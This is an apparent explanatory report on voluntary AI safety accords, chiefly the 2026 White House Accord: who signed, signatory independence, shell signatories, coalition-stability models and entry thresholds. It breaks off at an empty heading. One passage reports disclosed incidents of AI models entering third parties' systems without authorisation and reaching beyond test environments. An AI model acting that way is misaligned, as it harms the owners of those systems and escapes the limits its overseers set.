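# Membership and Independence Verification in Joint AI Safety Commitments

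## What is a joint AI safety commitment, and what does each signature add?

A joint AI safety commitment, or accord, is a voluntary promise about AI safety that two or more companies or states sign together and no court can enforce. Governments have sought accords where they have no binding AI law, and sometimes alongside such a law. Among signatories, the conduct of frontier developers matters most. These are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time.

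Nobody can enforce an accord, so much of its weight depends on who signs it. An accord is weaker if important companies are missing, or if companies that signed as separate parties follow the decisions of one owner or funder. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a good first example because its text is short and reporters have traced who did not sign and who wrote the draft.

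### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump published the accord on 29 September 2026, the day he hosted technology executives for lunch. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Six executives signed alongside Trump: Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

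Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. Most of the wording appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The first layer is internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to keep its models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team responsible for making sure the controls work and faults get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

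Infosecurity Magazine links the clause on hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering third parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord's text contains no penalties, and in September it had no timeline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which fits a promise without penalties. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards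 in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The later discussion of verifiers covers whether auditors can be independent when the companies choose and pay them.

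Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended the lunch without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Apple did not attend. In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed. His claim is true only if Microsoft and Amazon do not count as major labs, but both had signed earlier accords as developers of AI models.

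The draft came from Zuckerberg, one of the signatories. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) broke the story on the news site Semafor, and Politico confirmed it the same day. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) combines the two reports. Zuckerberg talked with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, then discussed a set of principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. All the sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the two accounts agree on who conceived the accord and who gathered support for it.

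### The accords before it

The closest precedent is a set of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023 from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023). The companies promised, among other things, to let internal and external teams attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) and to share safety findings with one another. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies had not settled how the test results would affect decisions to release a model, or when a company might publish its weights for anyone to download. They also noted that only four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for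 safety practices, five days after the announcement. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders.

The next accord, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was wider. The British and South Korean governments obtained it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 from 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government stressed the companies' promise that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The White House Accord of 2026 commits its signatories to monitor, audit and repair, but not to hold a model back. More organisations joined the Seoul commitments later, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated in February 2025.

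Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code exists to help companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act, which also applies to companies that don't sign. Kroet (2025) put the first group of signatories at 26. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

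The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had 26 signatories, but some major developers did not sign or signed only part of it. Meta declined. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of China's leading developers, had also not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

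States sign accords too. MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, counted 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Hidden dependence is also a problem among states, though it takes other forms, such as alliances and aid.

Membership in the company accords has been unstable, as the table shows for three of them. The first column lists each accord's members when it was announced.

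| Company | White House, 2023 | EU code, 2025 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | signed | signed | signed |
| Google | signed | signed | signed |
| OpenAI | signed | signed | signed |
| Amazon | signed | signed | attended only |
| Microsoft | signed | signed | attended only |
| Meta | signed | declined | signed |
| xAI | not on the list | one chapter of three | signed |

Only three of these companies signed all three documents in full. Readers can't learn much from the number of signatories alone. The European code has more than four times as many as the White House Accord, but Meta is not among them, and two companies that accepted the code are missing from the accord. Whether companies on longer lists keep their commitments more often is a separate and partly empirical question.

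### Parallel, conditional and joint commitments

Joint AI safety commitments all have a similar format, a list of undertakings followed by signatures, but what signatories agree to do can differ greatly. The terms determine how much damage a dependent signatory can do.

The simplest case is a set of parallel promises, in which each company commits to something about its own conduct, whatever the others do. The White House Accord is almost entirely of this kind. Its opening declares each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and each of the four layers concerns what a company does internally. If Meta abandoned the accord, Google's promise would still stand. That probably suited the drafter. The Vietnamese news site 24h, in *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* (2026), reports Zuckerberg's view that each laboratory should set its own pace of development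 rather than try to coordinate across the industry.

A conditional promise takes effect only if others do their part. For example, a company might promise to delay a training run if four named rivals delay theirs. Precautions take time and money, and a company that slows down alone may lose ground to one that does not, so it can promise more conditionally than it would risk promising alone. The White House Accord contains no such condition. An accord that did would need an entry condition, meaning the number, share or named list of signatories required before it binds anyone. Whether the accord took effect would then depend on who had signed.

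In an agreement to decide jointly, the signatories agree to accept the outcome of a future decision, such as a vote on a safety standard or on whether a member has broken one. The EU code has the beginnings of a structure for this. The European Commission describes a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, that has rules of procedure and a list of members and is meant to help signatories apply the code coherently. The White House Accord has less structure. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the text gives no rule for how a meeting would reach a decision or whether a company that disagreed would have to follow it. The December dates are the first visible product of these meetings, and government officials were present when the companies accepted them.

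One document can contain more than one kind of commitment, and a commitment can change from one kind to another over time. If the six companies' meetings start to produce standards that all of them have to meet, the accord will have become a joint decision-making body with no written rule for how many votes each company has.

### What a signature adds

A signature can add three separate things to a joint commitment. It can bring more of the risky activity under the commitment. It can be evidence that another party independently judged the commitment acceptable. If the signatories make decisions together, it also gives the signer a vote.

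Suppose that six companies sign an accord, and that company B is a subsidiary of company A, which appoints B's board and can tell B what to do. Company law calls this control, meaning the power to decide what another organisation does, whether through votes, board seats, contract or law. The numbers below are invented to show how a signature can do some of the three jobs but not others.

A signature can add coverage, which is the share of the relevant activity that the signatories carry out. If A does 20% of the world's frontier training and B does 10%, their signatures together cover 30%, even if B signed on A's orders. A subsidiary that actually monitors its models and admits an auditor makes those models safer to the same degree as an independent company would. But if A's signature already binds its whole group, B's adds nothing, because the 10% was already covered. For example, Musk signed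 for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, as Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* notes, and the White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead. If both names had appeared on the accord, the number of signatories would have risen to seven without any more models being covered.

The other problem is that A and B will tend to break their promises together. If each company keeps its promise with probability 0.8, the pair's expected coverage is 24% of frontier training, whether or not their decisions are linked. But if they decide separately, the chance that both break the promise, leaving none of that coverage, is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If B always follows A, the chance is 20%, five times as high.

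The loss of evidence is much larger. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the accord's text is sound, meaning workable and worth its cost. An independent company would sign a sound text with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.4, and, given the quality of the text, the companies' judgements are unrelated. Each independent signature then doubles the odds that the text is sound, so six multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64. If B signs whenever A does, B's signature is certain once A has signed, so it adds no evidence. The multiplier falls to 2⁵, or 32, the same as for five independent companies.

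Most ties are looser than that. One signatory depends on another, without being controlled by it, when acting against the other's wishes would harm its business, for example because the other is a large customer or a supplier that would be hard to replace. Suppose B copies A half the time and judges for itself the other half. Once A has signed, B will sign a sound text with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.7. B's signature therefore multiplies the odds that the text is sound by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, where an independent signature would double them. In this example, six signatures carry about as much information as 5.4 independent ones, so 5.4 can be treated as the effective number of signatories. This report later examines which ownership and supply ties actually exist among the companies.

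Companies with no ties to each other can also sign for a shared reason, which similarly weakens the evidence. The EU code offered signatories lighter scrutiny, so a signature may show only that a company wanted this benefit. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Pressure may also explain the six signatures that a president collected over lunch, although some guests declined to sign, which suggests that they could resist it.

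A subsidiary's signature is worthless as evidence, but its vote still counts in full, and its parent company controls that vote. If the six signatories decide by simple majority, a motion needs four votes. An independent company must persuade three others. Company A, which controls B's vote, must persuade only two, and if it controlled three of the other signatories, it would not need to persuade anyone. Each additional vote A controls makes the remaining companies' votes less likely to change the outcome. A sponsor is a party that funds, owns, supplies or directs other signatories and could use them to steer an accord in this way.

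A company whose signature helps one accord can therefore endanger another. Where the promises are parallel, a subsidiary that keeps its promise does good, and does little harm beyond making support for the accord look broader than it is. A conditional accord is more vulnerable, because a sponsor could use companies it already controls to help reach the number of signatories needed for the accord to take effect, binding its rivals while giving up little itself. Where signatories decide jointly, a sponsor that controls enough votes controls the accord.

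### Drafting is influence, not control

The reports about Zuckerberg do not establish that Meta is the sponsor of the White House Accord. The author of a text cannot control who signs it or what signatories do afterwards. Huang sought support from several executives, including Microsoft's Nadella, according to 24h, but Nadella did not sign. The signatories also disagreed on the wider question of AI development. The same report places Zuckerberg and Huang, who rejects calls for a pause, on the opposite side from Musk and Amodei.

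Whoever circulates the first draft of a short document a few days before a meeting still has influence, because there may be many texts that all the others would accept, and the drafter chooses which one they consider. Politico reported, according to 24h, that in August Zuckerberg had argued to Trump against an independent regulator modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. The accord that emerged in September has no regulator, no common auditor and no coordination of pace. Meta's authorship may explain this, but it may also have been the most that six rivals could agree on in less than a week, with an administration that favoured self-policing. The public record doesn't show how much each factor mattered. Meta's history with the EU code does suggest that authorship made a difference, since Meta declined to sign that code, which 13 independent experts had drafted, a year before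 it signed the accord drafted by its own chief executive.

The signatures are also limited as evidence because all six companies agreed to one company's draft. They show that each company found the four layers acceptable. If each company had written down the same four layers separately, that would have been strong evidence that the layers were the right ones.

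## How many signatories does an accord need to hold together?

A developer benefits when its rivals take precautions, whether or not it takes any itself. If precautions are expensive, each company has a reason to stay out of an accord, or to sign and leave later, while the others keep to it. No court can enforce the accord, so it lasts only if each signatory does better inside it than outside. Economists worked out when this condition holds for price-fixing cartels and then for environmental treaties, and most of the findings below come from those two fields. Models of AI developers are newer, and most of them have only two players.

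### Why members stay when outsiders earn more

The standard definition of a stable agreement comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which models an industry of identical firms. Some firms form a cartel and hold back production to raise the price. The rest sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they always earn more than the members. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who observed that other firms will give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

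However, a member may stay even when outsiders earn more, because its departure would shrink the cartel and lower the price. It has to compare its present profit with what it would earn outside a smaller cartel. Let M(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) an outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving. It is externally stable if O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining. A stable cartel meets both conditions.

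D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. Their argument starts with one firm and adds another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. This must stop, at the latest when no firms are left, and the last firm to join then has no reason to leave. In their numerical example, the only stable size is three, provided the industry has at least four firms. With six firms, each of the three members earns a profit of 0.1333, which would fall to 0.1322 if it left. An outsider earns 0.1422, which would fall to 0.1406 if it joined. These differences are only about 1%, so a small change in costs could make the cartel unstable. If firms are so numerous that one departure doesn't affect the price, no cartel is stable. The few developers at the frontier of AI are better placed, because the others would notice if one of them left.

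Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined a related number, k, as the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if nobody else does. Members of a smaller group would be better off if none of them cooperated. Even when the group has k or more members, those who stay out do better than those who cooperate.

### A worked example

Suppose eight equal developers could each restrain their frontier training. Each developer that restrains loses 10 but lowers a risk that all eight share, so each of the eight gains 3. A developer that restrained alone would therefore lose 10 and gain 3. The signatories of an accord decide together, and they restrain only if this leaves them better off than if none of them did.

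| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory if all of them restrain | Payoff to each outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 9 | Signatories give up restraint and everyone gets 0 |
| 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 | Stable |
| 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 | A member gains by leaving (12 instead of 5) |
| 8 | 24 − 10 = 14 | no outsiders | A member gains by leaving (21 instead of 14) |

Four is the stable size. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining, because a benefit of 9 is less than the cost of 10, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth developer stays out because it already gets 12 from the four's restraint and would get only 5 by joining. The example follows a model in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012), where the stable number is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit, rounded up. Here, 10/3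 rounds up to four. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, compares the mechanism to a carrot and stick. Members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, even though doing less also hurts them.

Now suppose that one of the four signatories is a shell, a company that trains no frontier models and so has nothing to restrain. Only the other three restrain themselves. Each gives up 10 and gets back 9, so it loses 1 for as long as it keeps its promise. Once the three notice this, the accord collapses, even though four companies signed it.

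Somebody may have set up the shell on purpose. If a fifth developer created it to bring the list up to four, that developer would collect 9 without restraining anything, whereas it would have received nothing under an honest count of three. Signatories therefore have to count acts of restraint, which they can't do from a list of names.

The mechanism also depends on members responding to one another, and the parallel promises of the White House Accord give them no way to do so. In the example, a developer that left a four-member accord of this kind would still get 9 from the restraint of the other three, instead of the 2 it gets as a member, so it would leave. Parallel promises last only if members give up little by keeping them or if leaving harms a member in some other way, such as by damaging its reputation. An entry condition can make the promises depend on one another, at least at the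 start.

### Why coalitions are small when cooperation is worth most

By the same arithmetic, the stable number of signatories can fall as cooperation becomes more valuable. Suppose restraint prevented more harm, so that each act of restraint gave every developer a benefit of 6. Two signatories would then be enough to make restraint worthwhile, since each would gain 12 at a cost of 10. A third developer would stay out, because it would get 12 by staying out and a net 8 by joining. The stable number would therefore fall from four to two. Among eight developers, the accord of four achieves a total net benefit of 56 out of a possible 112, while the accord of two achieves 76 out of a possible 304.

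Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also found that when many countries share a resource, an agreement that nobody can enforce does little to improve on what they would have done separately. In one standard version of the theory, each country chooses how far to cut its emissions, and each further cut costs steadily more. The stable coalition then has three countries, however steep the costs. Those three achieve 32% of the possible gains if there are six countries in all, 12% if there are ten and 3% if there are twenty, according to a formula in Karp and Simon. The laboratory experiments they review give moderate support to the prediction that few players will join.

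A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the promise is easy to keep. Karp and Simon cite two earlier studies in which coalitions with modest aims could do better than coalitions that tried to deal with the whole problem. The White House Accord fits this pattern. It attracted six companies with commitments to monitoring and audits, which are far less burdensome than slower development would be.

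Karp and Simon think the pessimism rests on an assumption about costs. They split a newcomer's decision into two steps. The newcomer first raises its effort to the level of the existing members, at a net loss to itself. Then all the members raise their effort further, because each now takes one more member's interests into account. The newcomer joins if its gain from this collective response outweighs its loss from the first step. If the cost of each extra unit of effort rises steadily or ever faster, the collective response is weak and no more than three countries join. If that cost rises more slowly beyond some point, the response can be strong enough to hold together a coalition of any size, up to full membership.

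Safety work might have costs of this kind. A company that has built the systems to monitor one model closely could perhaps extend them to all its models at little extra cost. But nobody has measured this cost curve for AI developers, and Karp and Simon warn that small differences in the numbers can determine whether a large coalition is stable.

### Penalties and benefits for members

In the worked example, a developer that leaves while the others carry on always gains 7, because it avoids a cost of 10 and loses a benefit of 3. Once four have signed, either a penalty of more than 7 on each outsider or a members-only benefit worth more than 7 would bring in the rest.

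Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, studied penalties of this kind for climate treaties. In his model, the only coalitions that were stable without sanctions cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on outsiders could sustain a large coalition. Rewards for members work on the same principle. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* notes that exclusive trade or research agreements have enlarged participation in such models. AI companies can't impose tariffs on one another, so a penalty would have to come from governments or customers. Governments can also provide rewards, such as the lighter scrutiny that signatories of the EU code expect.

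Rewards of this kind also give shell organizations a reason to sign, since a shell gives up nothing by agreeing to restraint and keeps the whole reward. An accord that offers its members something valuable therefore needs stricter checks on who they are than one that offers nothing.

### Repeated dealings

Companies that deal with each other for years can punish a defector later, but that alone may not be enough to hold an accord together. Barrett (1994) also modelled a treaty as an infinitely repeated game, allowing only punishments that the members would not later agree to call off. When many countries shared the resource, the result was just as poor. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) assumes that signatories cooperate only partly, and finds instead that the coalition can be large and can grow over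 time.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", meaning developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published that month, models whether two AI firms would do this without a government. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

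A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, which advances at a fraction g of top speed, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing together is therefore worth more than racing together only if the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant yearly rate, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing made both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and safety research advanced at half of top speed, the risk would have to be at least about 10% a year.

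The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels either can happen, since each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. An accord is probably most useful at these levels, because it can settle what each firm expects. Fudenberg and Koh also show that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

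In *Part III* of their report on AI chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model when either of two blocs would gain by cheating on an agreement. The agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning a race would be worth W. An uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe with probability p, and the first bloc to defect would win with probability q. Neither bloc gains by cheating if W(1 − p)q < 1. If p is 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74% when W is 1.5, or below 56% when W is 2. Fast detection keeps q near one half, because the other bloc can respond before the cheater has built a lead. The model assumes that losing the race is as bad as catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting.

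### Fear of catastrophe

An agreement is much easier to sustain if everyone knows exactly where disaster begins. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) illustrates this with an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Each group had six players, who started with €40 each and had ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it all. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, but the players could not communicate.

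Barrett worked out what a treaty would have changed. If all six players sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one withdraws, the other five do best to pay €84 between them, which leaves the outsider to supply the last €36 and keep only €4. No player gains by withdrawing, so all six stay in the treaty.

The result depends on the parties knowing the threshold. If they are uncertain where it is, a little more effort only makes disaster slightly less likely, and each party again does better by leaving the effort to others. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports the same contrast in experiments. Cooperation was almost certain when players knew the threshold and broke down when they did not. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did little to reduce cooperation.

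AI developers are in the uncertain case, since nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. Their fear of catastrophe makes an accord more valuable but, on this theory, no more stable. Their small number does help, because when only two or three companies are at the frontier, each one's restraint lowers the risk enough for that company to notice.

### How much harm can outsiders do?

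*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers that have no agreement. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity between teams, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

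Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, and more so when µ is small, because capability then counts for less. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Balancing the two effects gives s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en. When µ and e both equal 1, the probability is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

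The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, and an accord whose signatories really stopped racing each other would have a similar effect. If six of the ten teams sign and act as one, five competitors remain and the risk falls only from 90% to 80%. If nine sign, two competitors remain and the risk is 50%. It falls to zero only when the tenth joins. The last teams to sign therefore reduce the risk far more than the first, and a shell's signature makes no difference because it removes no competitor from the race.

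Schelling noticed that the number who cooperate is sometimes less important than the number who do not. If enough vessels hunt whales without limit, no group of whalers can gain by restraining itself, however large the group. In another of his examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and owners who cooperate each use their ship only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must cooperate, so that 30 of their ships are in use at once, along with the ten that belong to the other owners. With 120 owners, all of them must cooperate. New AI developers could similarly raise the number of signatories that an accord needs, even if no signatory left.

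Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Adding teams never lowers the risk in the paper's other two cases, in which teams know everything or nothing about capabilities.

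Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness. The two models differ in what a developer can do with the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives it a reason to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react when a rival speeds up, which discourages the rival from doing so. Openness should therefore help signatories that are ready to respond to a breach, but it could make an unrestrained race worse.

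### Counting names and measuring coverage

A count of signatories gives a company that trains one modest model the same weight as a company that trains the largest. Climate negotiations have the same problem, because every United Nations member takes part, however small its emissions. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues for negotiating only with the twenty or so largest emitters.

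Schelling adjusts the count by letting a player count as two if it has twice the effect on others and feels twice the effect from them. If one developer in the worked example were twice the size of the rest, it would supply two of the four units of restraint the accord needs, and three signatories would be enough. If every developer were half the size, the accord would need seven, because seven half-units make 3.5, just above the 3.3 at which restraint starts to pay off.

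Computing power is a natural but imperfect measure of a developer's size. Frontier training uses a great deal of it, but a company's total also includes the computing power that serves its users, and its chips may train another company's models. Developers also get different levels of capability from the same amount of computing. Many do not publish figures for individual training runs, so the shares in this example are invented.

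Suppose that five developers have 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the computing power used for frontier training. An accord among the three smallest would include most of the developers but only 40% of the computing power, less than the 60% held by the two largest. Shares of computing power can also mislead, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk depends only on the most capable firm. If capability follows computing power, an accord among the three smallest does nothing about today's risk, while one between the two largest covers all of it, but only until the third developer catches up.

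The signatories' share of computing power is the better measure for harms that add up across developers, such as everyday misuse. For a catastrophe that a single system could cause, the more important measures are how capable the best non-signatory is and how many months it would need to catch up with the signatories.

The White House Accord has six signatories, but that count is a poor guide to how much frontier training it covers. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it probably does less frontier training than the other five. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The accord may cover most frontier training in the United States but a smaller share of the world's.

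### A few unequal developers

The theory assumes equal players who decide separately, but frontier developers are unequal and do not always decide separately. Their small number helps because, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a few laboratories can identify partners and observe violations more easily, although each deal still takes resources to set up and verify. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a moratorium between two countries and expects that adding players would make it rational in fewer cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two equal players. It argues that its main findings would hold with more players but leaves a full analysis to later work.

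Inequality probably makes agreement harder. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) gave countries different sensitivities to pollution and found that this did not enlarge the very small stable coalition. A developer with a long lead has a reason to refuse an accord that would freeze the race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 1.5 would still join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. If it thought the risk was lower, the others could offer it concessions to join.

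Common control violates the assumption that developers decide separately, and it can make restraint easier. In the worked example, an owner of four of the eight developers would gain 12 and lose 10 from each act of restraint, so it would restrain all four without any accord. Affiliates also have less reason to race each other. But the owner can just as easily reverse the decision for all four at once. An outsider who saw four names on a list would wrongly expect the accord to survive one company's change of mind.

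## When should an accord take effect?

The promises in the White House Accord are mild enough that it hardly needs an entry condition. An accord that limited how fast companies develop their models would need one, so that no signatory would be bound until enough of the right parties had signed. Its drafters would have to decide how high to set the threshold, and whether to define it as a number, a share or a list of names.

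### Four treaties

After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. The treaty's text specifies which ratifications bring it into force.

| Treaty | Entry condition | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, from parties with at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989, after 15 months |
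| Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | December 1997 | February 2005, after just over seven years |
| Paris Agreement | 55 ratifications, from parties with at least an estimated 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016, after less than 11 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | September 1996 | Not in force after 30 years |

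The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect on the earliest date its text allowed. By then, 29 countries and the European Community, together accounting for about 82% of consumption, had ratified it. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave countries a reason to join early.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions. It had met the first condition by May 2002, but not the second. The United States, which produced 36.1% of the industrialised countries' emissions, had rejected the treaty the year before. The other industrialised countries produced 63.9%, but only 46.5% without Russia. No country could have blocked the treaty alone at the outset, but the American refusal gave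 Russia a veto. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

The Paris Agreement met a similar condition in ten months, partly because it lets each country set its own target. The coalitions in the previous section also attracted members quickly with modest promises. The Paris Agreement remains in force even though the United States has since left it twice. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its text provides otherwise. An entry condition therefore protects the first signatories only at the start. An AI accord that needs its largest members throughout would have to state that its obligations lapse if coverage falls below the required level.

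The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors. More than 170 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are not among them, and any one of the nine can keep the treaty from becoming law. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India had objected during the negotiations to a condition that required its own consent. The treaty has still been of some use, since its monitoring network operates and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century.

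AI developers would face the same trade-off. Suppose again that five developers do 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of frontier training. If an accord takes effect once its signatories account for 40% of that training, the three smallest can bring it into force on their own, but they would then restrain themselves while the two largest continued without restraint. At 50%, no single developer can block it. At 70%, the largest can, since the others have only 65%. At 90%, four of the five can block it, and at 100% all of them can. Higher thresholds therefore give more developers the power to demand something in return for signing, as Russia did.

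### Padding a count, and hiding a veto

If an accord only needs a certain number of signatories to take effect, a sponsor can reach that number with companies it controls. Suppose the accord above needs only five signatories, and the 12% developer wants it to start. It splits its business into three companies, and all three sign. With the 8% and 20% developers, that makes five signatories. The accord takes effect, but it covers the same 40% of frontier training as it would have if the developer had signed as one company.

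Splitting a company with a 12% share into three with 4% each does not help meet a 70% condition, because their shares still add up to 12%. The climate and ozone treaties also guard against inflated counts of ratifications. The European Union can ratify them alongside its member states, but its ratification does not count in addition to theirs.

A share-based condition also has weaknesses. A cloud company and the developer that rents its chips might both claim the same training run, which would inflate the total unless the accord assigned each run to one of them. Kyoto measured shares in a fixed year, which prevents manipulation, but a fixed year would soon be out of date for AI. Common control can also create a hidden veto. In the example, the 25% developer cannot block a 70% condition alone, because the others have 75%. But if it secretly controls the 8% developer, the two can withhold 33%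 and leave only 67%. The condition would stop a sponsor from inflating the membership, but the sponsor could still obstruct the accord through companies that appear to refuse independently.

Nobody can pad a list of named developers, but the list goes out of date as companies merge and new ones appear. A list from early 2026 would already have to treat xAI as part of SpaceX. If any single system could create the risk, a list of the most capable developers probably still comes closest to what an accord needs. A required share, combined with a count of separately controlled groups, is easier to meet and harder for one company to block.

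### Thresholds in the laboratory

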